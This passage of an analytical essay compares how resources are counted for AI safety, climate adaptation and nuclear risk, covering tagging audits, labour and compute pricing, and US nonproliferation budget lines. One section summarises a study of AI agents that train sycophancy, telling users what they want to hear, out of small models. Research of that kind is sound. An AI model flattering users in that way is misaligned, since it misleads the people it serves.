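A score of 2 also mixes how relevant the spending is with whether it would have happened anyway. If a donor agrees to pay for a $50 million road only because it includes $5 million of flood defences, the donor could argue that adaptation is the principal goal of the whole road, although nine tenths of the money goes to something else.

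The markers apply to a project's full cost, and the OECD describes them as descriptive rather than quantitative. But donors also have to report an amount of climate finance to the UN, so most turn the scores into percentages. The OECD's *Results of the survey on the coefficients applied* (2024) covers 30 donors, of which 20 mainly use fixed percentages. Of those 20, 19 count 100% of a project with a principal climate goal, and Switzerland counts 85%. They differ much more on significant goals. The table shows how much of a $100 million project with a significant adaptation goal various donors would normally count.

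| Donor | Amount counted |
|---|---|
| Czechia, Iceland, Poland, Slovenia | $100 million |
| Denmark, Germany, Japan | $50 million |
| European Union, Norway, Sweden | $40 million |
| Canada | $30 million |
| France's development agency (most common share) | $22 million |

Unlike the others, the French agency estimates each project's climate share first and derives the tag from that. Finland also judges case by case, and most often counts 20% of a project with a significant adaptation goal. The Netherlands normally counts 40%, but when it assessed some of its larger programmes individually, it counted between 1% and 27%. The comparison is rough because these donors fund different projects, but it suggests that a fixed 40% or 50% is about twice as high as a case-by-case estimate would be.

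### What the audits found

In *Assessing the credibility of how climate adaptation aid projects are categorised*, Weikmans, Roberts and colleagues (2017) re-examined all 5,200 projects that donors had tagged as adaptation in 2012. They concluded that the tags were almost entirely unreliable because no one had independently checked them. Three earlier studies they review found that 60% to 70% of the climate tags checked were wrong. Sweden's review of its own adaptation tags found that only half were right.

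The OECD objected to the methods of some of these studies. Searching for keywords misses relevant projects that use other words, the public descriptions are often short, and counting projects equally ignores that some cost thousands of dollars and others more than $100 million. These are fair points, but weighting projects by cost may not help the donors. In the 2010 data, the ten most expensive adaptation projects accounted for a third of the money, and the researchers who checked them thought all ten were scored too high.

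The aid charity CARE looked at fewer projects in more depth. CARE's *Developed nations hugely exaggerate climate adaptation finance for Global South* reports over-reporting of 41% across 111 projects, which made up 13% of adaptation finance from 2013 to 2017. *Climate Adaptation Finance* (2021) gives examples, including a bridge meant to relieve traffic in Hanoi and a disaster loan that the Philippines used to repay other loans.

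Nobody can check a whole database this way. *Using Text Classification with a Bayesian Correction for Estimating Overreporting* (2022) instead combines two hand-checked samples with software that classifies project descriptions. Checkers judged 4,757 projects from their database descriptions alone, and experts judged 117 from detailed project information. The same approach would suit AI safety grants. An assessor could classify thousands by their short public descriptions and read the full proposals for perhaps a hundred, starting with the largest.

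The European Union adapted the Rio markers for its own budget and reported that it spent €216 billion on climate action from 2014 to 2020. The European Court of Auditors' *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022) estimates that this was at least €72 billion too high, mostly because of how the EU counted farm payments. The reported total was at least 1.5 times the corrected one. An error of that size matters for the EU's promise to spend a fifth of its budget on the climate, but it changes the crowdedness score by only about 0.35 points.

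Fixed categories can be awkward, as one item of €17.5 billion shows. EU officials assumed that 20% of certain farm payments made a "moderate" contribution, which has a weight of 40%, and multiplied the two percentages to get 8%. The auditors replied that 8% was insignificant rather than moderate, and had other evidence that the payments did little. But a system with only three weights has to record a true contribution of 8% as either 0% or 40%.

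Weights can also rise when the people setting them want a large total. Development Initiatives' *Climate finance* shows that the share of aid with a climate tag has approached 100% in some sectors, which suggests that donors changed how they tag projects as well as what they fund. AI companies and funders that want to appear responsible have a similar incentive, so someone else should set the weights for their work.

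A project can also have several tags and be counted at full value under each. The OECD therefore tells users to subtract the overlap when they add up the totals for different goals. A grant to stop AI systems from helping with bioweapons raises the same problem. An assessor can count it in full for either AI risk or biological risk, but if they add the two totals, the grant's weights should sum to no more than 1.

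### Unequal researchers and the next dollar

Productivity varies greatly within a field. 80,000 Hours says that top performers often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median. Suppose that in a field of 100 people, five each achieve 20 times as much as each of the other 95. The weighted total is (5 × 20) + 95 = 195, and the five do just over half of the work. If one of the five leaves, the headcount falls by 1% but the weighted total falls by about 10%.

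The average productivity in this field is 1.95, but that isn't what a donor gets by hiring one more person. If W is the weighted total and q is the productivity of the next recruit, the recruit's value is

k · q ÷ W.

The average q affects only W. If the best people already have jobs and funding, the next recruit will probably be an ordinary researcher with a q of 1, about half the average. But a grant that frees one of the top five from a day of teaching each week adds 20 × 0.2 = 4, as much as four ordinary recruits.

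A low average weight can hide good opportunities in the same way. If 1,700 academics are given a weight of 0.025, each of them might help a little, or about 43 might do work as useful as a dedicated researcher's while the rest contribute nothing. The resource total is the same in both cases, but in the second, a funder who can recognise the 43 gets full value for a grant. A low average weight is therefore a poor reason to turn down an academic's application.

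### When to weight

For direct effort, the nominal figure should come first, because other people can check a list of staff or grants but not a guess that one laboratory is twice as good as another. The main exception is a budget that covers several problems, where the assessor should include only the relevant share.

Indirect effort always needs a weight if it is included in the total, since an unweighted count of 90,000 academics would be almost useless for measuring how neglected AI safety is. It is often simpler to leave indirect effort out and adjust solvability instead. 80,000 Hours once counted resources that help by accident but stopped because this proved impractical, according to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*.

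An assessor who uses weights should also publish the nominal total. Climate donors already do something similar, reporting "climate-related" amounts to the OECD and "climate-specific" amounts to the UN, using different methods. With both totals and the weights, a reader who thinks a weight of 0.2 is too generous can substitute 0.025 and see how the total changes. Publishing both also prevents unfair comparisons, such as one between a nominal total for AI safety and a quality-adjusted total for nuclear risk.

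For AI safety, the choice between those two weights matters much less than it did in 2020, when it moved the crowdedness score by one point with 100 dedicated researchers. About 2,100 people now work directly on AI safety, including academics outside the usual organisations. Adding 1,700 adjacent academics brings the total to about 2,140 with Shlegeris's implied weight and 2,440 with Leech's, so the scores differ by only 0.1 points.

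## Putting money, labour, compute and attention in one unit

Even with the right weights, an assessor needs exchange rates to add up figures that are in different units. Grants are measured in dollars, staff in full-time equivalents, computing power in hours of chip time and public support in numbers of people.

The crowdedness table from 80,000 Hours already supplies one, since it equates a full-time worker with $100,000 a year. It also has a column for active supporters, in which 1 million supporters get the same score as 1,000 staff. It follows that

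1 full-time worker = $100,000 a year = 1,000 active supporters,

which makes one supporter worth $100 a year.

### Taking the largest input or adding them all

Under 80,000 Hours' largest-input rule, the column with the lowest score decides the result. Adding the inputs together gives the same score when one is much larger than the rest. For a problem with $10 billion a year and 1,000 staff, the inputs add up to $10.1 billion, which scores 2.0, the same as the money alone.

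Adding the inputs instead of counting only the largest changes the score most when the inputs are equal. A problem with $100 million, 1,000 staff and 1 million supporters has three inputs that each count as $100 million. It scores 6 under the largest-input rule and 5.0 if the inputs are added, for a total of $300 million. Three inputs can't total more than three times the largest, so the two methods differ by at most 2 · log₁₀ 3, or about one point. With only money and staff, the maximum difference is 0.6 points.

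The largest-input rule is right if the $100 million pays the 1,000 staff, because the money and the labour are then the same resource, but if the staff are all volunteers, the two should be added. The rule works well for a quick ranking, but an assessor with more time should remove the overlap and add what is left.

### Grants already pay most salaries

The easiest mistake is to count both a grant and the staff it pays. If a $1 million grant employs five full-time researchers for a year, listing it as $1 million plus five person-years of labour counts their work twice.

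In AI safety, McAleese counted about 1,100 FTEs in 2025, and the donors in Manifund's table gave about $566 million. Grants pay most of these staff, so adding all of them at $100,000 each, for a total of $676 million, would count much of their funding twice. The clearest exceptions are about 110 people at AI companies and 135 in government bodies. Adding only those 245 gives about $590 million. Universities pay some of the others, but McAleese's lists don't show how many. If the total already includes company or government spending, adding the staff paid from it would also count them twice.

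Here double counting lowers the crowdedness score by only 0.1 points, partly because $100,000 is a low figure for the cost of an AI researcher. At $300,000 each, adding everyone's labour would give a total of $896 million instead of $640 million and lower the score by 0.3 points. In a field that spent all its grants on salaries, double counting would double the total.

Comparing staff numbers with grant totals is still a useful check. Dividing the $566 million among the remaining 855 people gives about $660,000 each, far more than a typical nonprofit researcher costs. Some of the money covers later years or pays for computing power, and some probably goes to people McAleese missed. If the salaries had exceeded the grants, the list of funders would have to be incomplete.

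Grant lists don't show the unpaid value of work done by volunteers and people on low pay. That value is what the organisation would have to pay someone else for the same work, minus what it pays now. A volunteer who spends one day a week on work that would cost $150,000 a year full time contributes $30,000. A researcher who earns $80,000, and whose replacement would cost $200,000, contributes $120,000 on top of the grant that pays her. The calculation leaves out the $1 million she could have earned at an AI company, because that measures her sacrifice rather than the work the field receives.

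### Three ways to price a year of work

The simplest way to price labour is to add overheads, such as office space and management, to salary. Manifund's bulletin mentions some current pay offers. Survival and Flourishing Corp, which organises SFF's grant rounds, is offering $250,000 to $350,000 for engineers and $100,000 to $150,000 for a product manager. Schmidt Sciences offers its AI fellows $160,000. With overheads, $200,000 is a reasonable round figure for a nonprofit researcher, twice the rate in 80,000 Hours' table.

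A better price is replacement cost, which is what it would cost to find, train and pay someone else to do the same work. It corrects for people who accept low pay. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, report paying human researchers $150 an hour, or $300,000 for a year of 2,000 hours. Replacement cost is hard to estimate for someone with rare skills, since nobody knows how well the next-best candidate would do.

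The remaining method is to ask organisations how much money they would give up to keep a recent hire. 80,000 Hours' *2018 talent gaps survey* (2018) shows how little data such estimates can rest on. 80,000 Hours aimed to include at least one person from every organisation that was founded by committed effective altruists and had full-time staff. The sample was 37 people, not all of whom answered every question. Three worked at 80,000 Hours itself, two at Animal Charity Evaluators and only one at AI Impacts. An average across such different organisations is a poor guide to the price of an AI safety researcher. Managers may also overstate how much they need their staff, because the question is hypothetical.

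Even accurate answers would be the wrong figures to use in a resource total, because they measure the value of a person's work rather than its cost. Suppose good researchers are so scarce that organisations would give up $1 million to keep each one for a year. The table shows how this invented figure would change the score for 1,100 people.

| Basis | Price per FTE | Value of 1,100 FTEs | Crowdedness score |
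|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours' table | $100,000 | $110 million | 5.9 |
| Salary and overheads | $200,000 | $220 million | 5.3 |
| Replacement cost | $300,000 | $330 million | 5.0 |
| What organisations would give up | $1 million | $1.1 billion | 3.9 |

The last row makes the problem look crowded because it is short of people, which is the opposite of what the score should do.

80,000 Hours has used a similar unit, the "donor dollar", to evaluate its own work. It defines an outcome's value in donor dollars as what a donor would have to spend at the current margin to cause something about equally valuable, and treats one donor dollar as roughly $1 given to the EA Long-Term Fund. It warns that returns diminish, that the margin moves over time and that people disagree hugely about what extra funding is worth. A benchmark fund can also close, as the Long-Term Future Fund, probably the one 80,000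 Hours meant, did in August 2026. Donor dollars are useful for comparing achievements, but a resource total should measure the resources going into a problem.

No single price for labour suits every problem. If a charity hires health workers for $5,000 a year each, pricing their labour at $100,000 each makes it look 20 times as large as the money that pays for it. Using actual local costs avoids this.

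### What donated compute is worth

When a grant pays for computing power, the grant total already includes it. Donated compute, such as Nvidia's five-year, $250 million pledge to British researchers, needs its own price. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) reports that researchers will get access through British cloud companies, but doesn't explain how Nvidia arrived at the value. It could mean several things:

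- **List price** is what a customer would pay for the same chip time at published rates. Large customers often pay less.
- **Cost** is what Nvidia and its partners spend to supply the chip time. If that were 40% of the list price, a gift valued at $50 million would cost them $20 million.
- **Scarcity value** is what the chip time is worth to researchers who can't easily get it elsewhere. It could exceed the list price if AI companies have already booked most of the available chips. It could also be lower, since a university lab that receives $10 million of compute might have been willing to pay only $3 million for it.

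If Nvidia donates chip time to a field, the best price to use in the resource total is its replacement cost, meaning what another donor would pay for the same time after any discounts. Nvidia's own cost measures how generous the company is being, and pricing the time at its scarcity value would make a field that is short of chips look crowded.

The assessor should count only the compute that researchers use. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that the cloud companies and terms for the commitment weren't yet settled. It also lists five startups in which Nvidia plans to invest, including one that works on quantum error correction, but those investments don't belong in an AI safety total.

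The terms of the pledge matter because compute is getting cheaper. If Nvidia provides $50 million of compute every year at that year's prices, researchers will get more chip time each year. But suppose it has promised a fixed amount of chip time each year, worth $50 million in the first year. If prices fall 30% a year, the fifth year's compute will be worth $12 million, and the whole five-year pledge about $139 million.

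Falling prices also make it hard to compare one year with another. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that no ready-made price index suits AI research, because compute prices fall rapidly and wages don't. They propose measuring growth in research effort by weighting the growth of each input by its share of spending:

growth in effort = sum over all inputs of (share of spending × growth in quantity)

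If a field spends two thirds of its money on people and a third on compute, then 10% more staff and 40% more compute increase its effort by about 20%. Total spending might grow by much less if the extra compute is cheap.

The price put on Nvidia's pledge barely affects a total for AI safety, because $50 million is only 3% of the roughly $1.65 billion that donors are committing in 2026. The price matters much more for compute inside AI companies. The middle estimate of company safety work included $1.2 billion of compute, valued at roughly what the companies pay. If outsiders would have to pay twice as much for the same chips, using their price would raise the combined total for companies and donors from $3.1 billion to $4.3 billion and lower the score by 0.3 points. Counting gifts at list price but company compute at cost would make the gifts look too large by comparison.

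### When AI agents do the research

In a study done at Anthropic, Chen and colleagues built agents that do alignment research. Each agent reads earlier research, proposes a way to train a fault such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) out of a small model, trains the model for about half an hour, checks its scores on safety tests, and then tries again. Five agents work on the same fault for up to 48 hours and share their results. Experienced human researchers proposed methods for seven faults, and the agents found a better method for each, after 6.4 hours on average.

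An agent costs about $4 an hour in AI model fees. A full run of 240 agent-hours costs $960, whereas 240 hours of human work at $150 an hour would cost $36,000. The $4 doesn't cover the chip on which the agent trains the small model. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they spent about $18,000, including compute, on 800 agent-hours in an earlier experiment, or about $22 an hour. At that rate, the full run would cost about $5,300.

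The assessor could count either the bill or the human work it replaced. The $36,000 is probably too high. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, so Chen and colleagues don't treat the contest as a direct comparison. The agents' best method was also the luckiest of about 150 attempts, many of them alike. On sycophancy, 98% of the attempts used the same basic approach, and nobody would have paid people to try so many versions of it. Success on small models also may not carry over to large ones. When Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best ideas on a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

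The total cost of work on a problem can understate how much has already been done, because cheap work uses up opportunities just as expensive work does. If AI agents have tried every obvious way to reduce sycophancy, a human researcher who starts now will find little left to do.

The right figure depends on what the donor can buy next. Suppose people have worked H hours on a task and agents A hours, that an hour of either is equally useful, and that progress is k times the logarithm of total hours. If the donor's next hour of work costs p dollars, an extra dollar is worth

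k ÷ (p · (H + A)).

We should therefore price every hour, past or present, human or AI, at what the donor would pay for another one. At $150 per human hour and $4 per agent-hour, 1,000 human hours and 9,000 agent-hours cost $186,000. But the total should be $1.5 million for a donor who can only hire people, and $40,000 for one who can run more agents. Cheap agents make the task look more crowded to the first donor and less crowded to the second.

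A published total has to be useful to both kinds of donor. It should include the bill for the agents' compute, which other people can check, and list agent-hours separately so that readers can apply their own price. Anthropic's figure for safety compute probably already includes the compute its agents use, so adding the human work they replaced would count the same resource twice.

The choice of hourly rate could make a large difference. Suppose each of the 240 company safety staff in the middle estimate gets six hours of work from agents for every hour they work themselves, the ratio found among Anthropic's employees. That would be 1,440 agent-years, which would cost $12 million at $4 an hour, $63 million at $22 an hour and $432 million at the human rate.

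### Attention

Some signs of public attention are easy to count, such as campaign group members, petition signatures, news articles and answers to opinion polls. But public concern has no market price, so these counts can't be converted directly into money. They also represent very different amounts of time, since signing a petition takes a minute and organising a local campaign can take hundreds of hours.

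80,000 Hours' rate of 1,000 supporters to one full-time worker makes sense if a supporter gives about two hours a year, a thousandth of a working year, but not if they only tell a pollster that they are worried. Suppose 100 million people said they were worried about AI. Many of them would do nothing about it, or would be worried about their jobs rather than about losing control of AI systems. Counting each of them as $100 a year would still give $10 billion a year and a score of 2. Under the largest-input rule, that score would replace the 4.5 from the grants, even though it is based on the least reliable figure.

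Attention also tends to turn into other inputs. A worried person may donate, or voters may persuade a government to fund a research institute. That money is already in the total, so counting the attention as well would count the same contribution twice. Public concern can also make other work more productive, for example by making legislators more willing to meet campaigners. An assessor should count volunteers' hours as labour and leave other attention out of the total. Polls and membership figures are still worth reporting separately, since they help campaigners judge how much public support to expect.

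### When inputs can't replace one another

A single sum assumes that a dollar of one input can replace a dollar of another. Researchers who need to run experiments can't make up for a lack of chips by hiring more colleagues. Economists often describe such cases with a production function in which the ease of substitution is adjustable:

E = (a · C^r + (1 − a) · L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ.

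E is effective effort, C is compute, L is labour, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the importance of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is very large, the inputs add up. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function used earlier for direct and indirect effort. When σ is close to zero, the scarcer input limits effective effort, and more of the other adds almost nothing.

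Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI research from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how compute per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages, and got a σ of 2.58, which means that compute and labour replace each other easily. When they then assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models, so that each experiment takes more compute as models grow, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

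Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of the compute used for training. That assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant in their data, which they admit could badly distort the lower estimate. A different way of calculating compute prices reduced the higher estimate to 0.89. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They also cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%, which is hard to reconcile with the one-third assumption.

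Without good estimates of σ, economists have to assume a value in their models. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) sets σ to 1 for compute and scientists. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes σ is below 1 between the tasks that make up AI research, so progress on some tasks can't fully make up for neglect of others.

All this work concerns AI research in general, and σ probably varies within safety research. A mathematician working on theory may need almost no compute. But finding faults that appear only after a model has worked on its own for days takes many long experiments, which Chen and colleagues expect to slow down even automated researchers.

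Comparing two invented fields that each spend $200 million a year shows how much σ matters. One splits the money evenly between compute and labour, while the other spends $10 million on compute and $190 million on labour. Both have a crowdedness score of 5.4. If a is 0.5 and progress is logarithmic, an extra dollar in the balanced field is worth the same whatever σ is. The table shows the value of an extra dollar in the unbalanced field relative to the balanced one.

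| σ | Extra dollar of compute | Extra dollar of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Very large (inputs add up) | 1 | 1 |
| 2.58 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 19 | 0.05 |
| Close to zero | 20 | 0 |

If σ is 2.58, the sum misstates the value of an extra dollar by less than a factor of three. If σ is 0.5, the sum understates the value of compute and overstates the value of labour, each by a factor of 19, or 2.6 points.

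The sum works at any σ if funders can buy whichever input is scarce, because they can then shift money towards it until the last dollar spent on compute brings as much progress as the last dollar spent on labour. The sum becomes unreliable when money can't quickly buy the scarce input, as seems to be the case in AI safety. Donors' commitments roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026, while the number of people in the field probably grew by less than 50%.

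People who can choose good grants may be the scarcest input. Manifund's table lists about 140 full-time-equivalent staff across 13 funders that together expect to give $1.85 billion in 2026, or about $13 million per person. The OpenAI Foundation has named only three people on its AI resilience team, who would be responsible for the $250 million that Manifund expects it to give. Priced at $100,000 each, all 140 would add $14 million to a combined dollar total, less than 1% of the money they hand out. If half of them quit, that total would hardly change, but many good projects might go unfunded. Someone deciding whether to become a grantmaker should therefore give more weight to the number of grantmakers than to the amount of money available.

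## Counting resources for nuclear, biological and climate risk

Governments and investors provide most of the money for reducing nuclear, biological and climate risk, usually with other goals as well. For example, a programme against nuclear smuggling also replaces hospital equipment, and a solar farm sells electricity. Totals for these risks therefore depend more on deciding how much of each budget to count than on finding every funder.

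### Nuclear risk: from $10 billion to $1 billion

80,000 Hours once estimated that governments and others devoted $10 billion or more a year to preventing nuclear war. It then lowered this to a "quality-adjusted" $1–10 billion, for two reasons. Much of the spending protected a single country, or gave it an advantage over another, without making nuclear war less likely in general. Much also went to stopping new countries from getting nuclear weapons, which has little to do with the most harmful scenarios, in which existing nuclear powers fire hundreds of warheads.

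80,000 Hours' current profile, *Nuclear weapons*, keeps an estimate of about $10 billion for government spending but adjusts it for quality to about $1 billion. It explains that governments concentrate on terrorism and nonproliferation because nuclear-armed states can all agree that nobody else should have the weapons. Preventing a large war between those states gets little attention. 80,000 Hours also doubts that American military budgets follow a strategy. Jeffrey Lewis, a political scientist with a background in arms control, told the organization that rivalry between the Navy, Army and Air Force affects the budgets far more than strategy does.

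Counting $1 billion instead of $10 billion is equivalent to weighting every dollar at 0.1, and it raises the crowdedness score from 2 to 4. 80,000 Hours says only that $1 billion sounds reasonable but is extremely uncertain, and doesn't derive the weight.

The starting figure is also a guess. The profile lists about $2.5 billion for the nonproliferation, emergency and counterterrorism work of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US warheads. It adds about $1 billion for the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency and smaller sums for international bodies, such as $125 million for the organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban. These come to just under $4 billion. The total would reach $10 billion if China and Russia spent about $3 billion each, but their finances are opaque.

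80,000 Hours then divides the $1 billion by a salary of $50,000 to get about 20,000 people. Because the $1 billion is what remains after a 90% discount, the 20,000 is also a discounted figure, not a headcount. Dividing the full $10 billion by $50,000 would give 200,000 people, although much of the money must pay for equipment and buildings rather than staff.

### Ruhl's criticism and the reply

Christian Ruhl, who has studied nuclear risk for Founders Pledge, thinks a range of $1–10 billion for spending on nuclear risk is misleading. He expects it to include nonproliferation, the security of nuclear materials, reactor safety and probably some upkeep of the weapons themselves. Much of this is at best distantly connected to preventing nuclear war. He compares counting it all to adding up spending on AI ethics and AI capabilities and concluding that AI safety isn't neglected.

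He also found that the largest single grant under "nuclear issues" in a database of peace and security grants came from a US government agency and paid for storing spent nuclear fuel in Maryland.

Ruhl proposes going through the relevant budgets one by one. An assessor would add up the arms control parts of the State Department's budget, the budgets of some Pentagon bodies such as the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and a handful of others, then put a margin of uncertainty around the total. He expects this to give a much lower number. The State Department's arms control bureau, for example, had a budget of $31.2 million in 2013.

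A reader replied that most of the work on Ruhl's list does help prevent nuclear war, even if it isn't the best way. War becomes more likely as more countries get nuclear weapons, and nobody can build one without fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction. Faulty systems can also cause accidents. The reader added that 80,000 Hours had already discounted the total for poor targeting.

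The reply is a good argument against giving this work a weight of zero, but it doesn't justify weighting all of it equally. A treaty inspector and a guard at a spent fuel store may both reduce nuclear risk, but by very different amounts. Applying a single discount to $10 billion ignores that difference, which Ruhl's method can account for.

### Adding up the US budget lines

A short version of the method can use four sets of budget documents. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) breaks down the agency's $2.37 billion nonproliferation account by main programme. The Department of State's *Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) lists $18.4 million for the bureau that now handles both arms control and nonproliferation. The Department of War's *FY2027 Security Cooperation Justification Book* lists $282.8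 million for Cooperative Threat Reduction, a programme that began by securing nuclear material in the former Soviet Union. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* describes what each NNSA programme does, and these descriptions are the main evidence for how much of each programme to count.

The amounts in the table are for the 2026 financial year, except for the State Department's nonproliferation aid, which is its request for 2027. The shares in the last two columns are judgements about how much of each line helps to prevent nuclear war.

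| Budget line | Amount ($m) | What it pays for | Low share | High share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA: Nonproliferation and Arms Control | 212 | Treaty verification, safeguards, export reviews | 50% | 100% |
| State Department: arms control bureau | 18 | Running costs, without salaries | 50% | 100% |
| NNSA: research and development | 809 | Detecting warheads, weapons production and explosions | 10% | 50% |
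| NNSA: Global Material Security | 525 | Guarding radioactive material, stopping smugglers | 5% | 25% |
| NNSA: Material Management and Minimization | 328 | Removing weapons-usable material from civilian sites | 5% | 25% |
| State Department: nonproliferation aid | 290 | Export controls, sanctions, international inspectors | 5% | 25% |
| Cooperative Threat Reduction | 283 | Nuclear, biological and chemical security abroad | 5% | 25% |
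| NNSA: counterterrorism and incident response | 531 | Emergency teams, forensics | 0% | 10% |
| **Total before weighting** | **about 3,000** | | | |
| **Weighted total** | | | **$267 million** | **$1,044 million** |

The unweighted total scores 3.0 for crowdedness. The weighted totals score 5.1 and 4.0.

These budget lines are as mixed as Ruhl said. Global Material Security is helping remove blood irradiation machines that contain radioactive caesium from American hospitals and laboratories, which makes a dirty bomb harder to build but has almost no bearing on a war between the United States and Russia. The emergency teams helped protect the 2026 football World Cup. Part of the State Department's aid goes to stopping China from taking American semiconductor technology, and part to defences against drones in Latin America. An undated record on OpenOMB's *Nonproliferation, antiterrorism, demining,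 and related programs* lists $95 million from the same aid account for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons.

Even the budget line with "arms control" in its name covers mixed work. It pays to refurbish a Texas facility where experts test ways to verify warheads under future treaties, which is what Ruhl wants to count. But it also pays for technical reviews of roughly 10,000 export licence applications.

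The $18.4 million for the State Department bureau leaves out salaries, which the department budgets centrally. The department expects to spend about $3.5 billion on salaries for 17,236 American employees in 2027, or just over $200,000 each. If the bureau had 300 of these employees, its total cost would be about $80 million. Missing salaries may also explain why 80,000 Hours gives only $8 million for the old arms control bureau, while Ruhl found $31.2 million.

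The table covers only the United States. If the rest of the world combined spends the same amount, the range becomes about $530 million to $2.1 billion, with 80,000 Hours' current figure of $1 billion near the middle. Ruhl's method therefore supports that figure fairly well, although it gives a total far below the original $10 billion. An assessor who counted only the two arms control lines, at full value, would get $230 million for the United States.

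The largest uncertainty is whether to count NNSA's weapons account, which isn't in the table. The account pays for maintaining and replacing warheads, and it received $20.4 billion in 2026. Some people believe a reliable arsenal prevents war by deterring attack. Counting just 5% of the account as spending on preventing war would add $1.0 billion, as much as the high estimate for everything else. Others believe new warheads encourage an arms race and make war more likely. Leaving the account out, as 80,000 Hours in effect does, is reasonable as long as nobody knows which effect is larger.

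The choice of budget also affects how neglected a problem appears to be over time. NNSA requested $7.4 billion more for 2027, an increase of 29%, but almost all of the extra money is for weapons. The request for the whole nonproliferation account rises by 1%. Within it, Global Material Security falls by 26% and emergency response rises by 29%. Weighted by the shares in the table, the total falls by about 4%, partly because the Pentagon also requested less for Cooperative Threat Reduction. An assessor who followed NNSA's total budget would conclude that nuclear risk was becoming much less neglected, even though spending on preventing nuclear war was roughly flat.

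### What donors give

Philanthropy provides a very small part of the money. 80,000 Hours puts it at about $30 million a year and cites a Founders Pledge estimate that it fell from around $50 million to around $35 million. The annual totals vary a lot. A forecasting question, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, lists these figures from the Peace and Security Funding Map, a database of grants:

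| Year | Grants for nuclear issues |
|---|---|
| 2016 | $45.9 million |
| 2017 | $72.9 million |
| 2018 | $83.7 million |
| 2019 | $49.8 million |
| 2020 | $33.5 million |
| 2021 | $27.2 million |

The average is $52 million. An assessor who used only 2018 would get a figure three times as high as one who used only 2021. Some of the variation probably comes from multi-year grants, so an average over several years is a better guide than any single year.

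Much of the decline followed the MacArthur Foundation's decision to leave the field. According to the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, the foundation had given $104 million to 87 organisations since 2014. Its board then concluded that the programme had no clear path to its goal of ending production of weapons-usable material and eliminating the stockpiles by 2025. MacArthur made $30 million in final grants over three years. Toma (2022) estimated that its exit would leave a gap of about $5 million a year after 2023, after accounting for new funders such as Longview Philanthropy.

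The Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports a further $5.44 million for 12 projects, including a study of how to verify a ban on nuclear weapons in space and a dialogue between China and the West. Founders Pledge, Longview Philanthropy and PAX sapiens founded the consortium, which planned a second round for spring 2026. Two rounds of that size would total about $11 million, though some of it may overlap with the members' own grants.

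A reasonable range for philanthropy in 2026 is therefore $25 million to $45 million, which scores between 7.2 and 6.7. The estimate is rough, but a better one would hardly change the score.

The first round drew nearly 500 applications, and the consortium funded about one in 40. This suggests that the field is short of money rather than people with ideas, though the funding rate doesn't show how many of the rejected projects were good.

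The difference between $30 million from donors and $1 billion from governments amounts to three points on the crowdedness scale, and people disagree about which number a donor should use. One calculation used $4 billion, the average of 80,000 Hours' earlier range, for total resources and $47 million for annual philanthropy. On those figures, losing every private donor would reduce total resources by only 1.2%, which makes MacArthur's departure look unimportant.

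That conclusion follows only if government money can replace private money, and often it can't. An American official can't easily run an informal dialogue with Chinese experts, or publish a study arguing that American plans are dangerous. The nonprofits that do such work are small. Three of the largest, the Arms Control Association, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and Ploughshares Fund, have about 70 staff in total. The philanthropic total is therefore the better guide for a donor considering this kind of project, while the $1 billion is a better starting point for comparing nuclear war as a whole with other problems.

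### Preparing for a war that has already started

Ruhl also found that nuclear donors spend almost all their money on preventing the first use of a nuclear weapon. He searched the grants database for work on what happens after first use, such as keeping a limited war from growing, ending it, or feeding people if smoke blocks the sun. Even with doubtful cases included, this work received at most one thirtieth of the total. James Acton, who co-directs a nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment, said he would be surprised if the share was even that high.

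With $30 million in total philanthropy, one thirtieth is $1 million a year, which gives the usual maximum score of 10.

A critic argued that counting only past spending makes work on responding to nuclear war look more neglected than it is, because governments would spend enormous sums once a war began. If the chance of full-scale nuclear war in a given year were 0.1%, and governments would spend $1 trillion responding to it, the expected spending would be $1 billion a year. This adjustment doesn't apply to prevention, because money spent after a war starts can't prevent it.

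The arithmetic is right, but money spent after the first explosion can't replace preparation. It can buy food and shelter, but it comes too late to fund years of research on how American and Chinese leaders might agree to stop fighting. The $1 billion therefore belongs in a count of relief resources and shouldn't be set against the $1 million for preparation.

A stronger objection is that the work may be neglected because outsiders can't do much to control an escalating war. Parts of the US military also plan for this stage, but their budgets are secret and can't be counted. So the score of 10 applies to private funding and is probably too high for the problem as a whole.

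### Biological risk: one purpose or several

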